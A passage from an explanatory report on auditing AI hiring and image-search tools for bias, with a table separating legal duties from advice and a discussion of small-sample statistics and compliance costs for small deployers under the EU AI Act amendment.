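| Obtain | Evidence that the score predicts performance in this job | Advice, but often essential to defend a disparate-impact claim in the US |
| Test | An independent audit by sex and race within the past year | Law in New York City |
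| Test | Its own applicants' results, including by age and disability where it can lawfully do so | Advice |
| Contract | Access to logs, notice of changes, results by group, and help with claims | Advice |
| Contract | Confirmation that the tool's provider has a written agreement with the supplier of any paid model inside it | The agreement is law in the EU from December 2027; checking it is advice |
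| Monitor | Human oversight, the tool's operation and its logs | Law in the EU from December 2027 |
| Monitor | Pass rates by group after every update | Advice |
| Inform | Candidates, before the tool assesses them | Law in New York City; law in the EU from December 2027 |
| Inform | Applicants whose video interviews AI will analyse, and get their consent | Law in Illinois |
| Stop | The tool infers emotions from faces or voices | Law in the EU |
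| Stop | Disabled applicants have no reasonable alternative | Law in the US for most employers |
| Stop | The supplier won't provide results by group, or can't show that the pictures add useful information | Advice |

The last row should rule out most tools of this kind. An employer can't defend a portrait's score for "reliable" or "intelligent" as accurate. For recorded interviews, the employer could run the tool twice, once with the video and once with only a transcript. If the tool predicts job performance equally well from the transcript, the video adds legal risk and no benefit. The employer could also run a counterfactual test on a sample of recordings, changing only the face.

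A small employer can't learn much from its own numbers. Suppose the tool passes 20 of 40 men and 16 of 40 women. The impact ratio is 0.8, but the 95% interval for the gap in pass rates runs from 12 percentage points in the women's favour to 32 in the men's. The employer needs results pooled across many customers, which usually only the tool's supplier can provide.

### The cost for small deployers

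The strongest practical objection to these duties and checks is their cost. A firm with ten employees can't employ an auditor and a lawyer for each tool it buys. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendment mostly postponed those demands. This criticism is persuasive because the delay doesn't reduce the cost of compliance.

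The amendment reduced some costs. Smaller companies can use a simplified form for technical documentation, and providers can scale their quality management to their size. The relief extends to "small mid-caps", which Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* describes as firms with fewer than 750 employees that are also below a financial limit. But these changes mainly help companies that build high-risk tools, rather than the shops or clinics that buy them.

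For uses that aren't high-risk, a basic check is practical. If three people each label the first ten results for 200 queries, at ten seconds per picture, the labelling takes about 17 hours in total. Writing the queries and analysing the results might take a few more days. A small photo library could do this before launch and repeat part of it after each update.

Hiring tools cost more to check, but if an employer skips the check, the applicants whom the tool wrongly rejects bear the harm, and they are less able than the employer to detect the problem. A small employer can also avoid this expense by not ranking people by their appearance.

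Requiring large developers to test each released version and publish the results would probably save small deployers more than another delay would. Small deployers would still have to test their own queries, pictures and tags.
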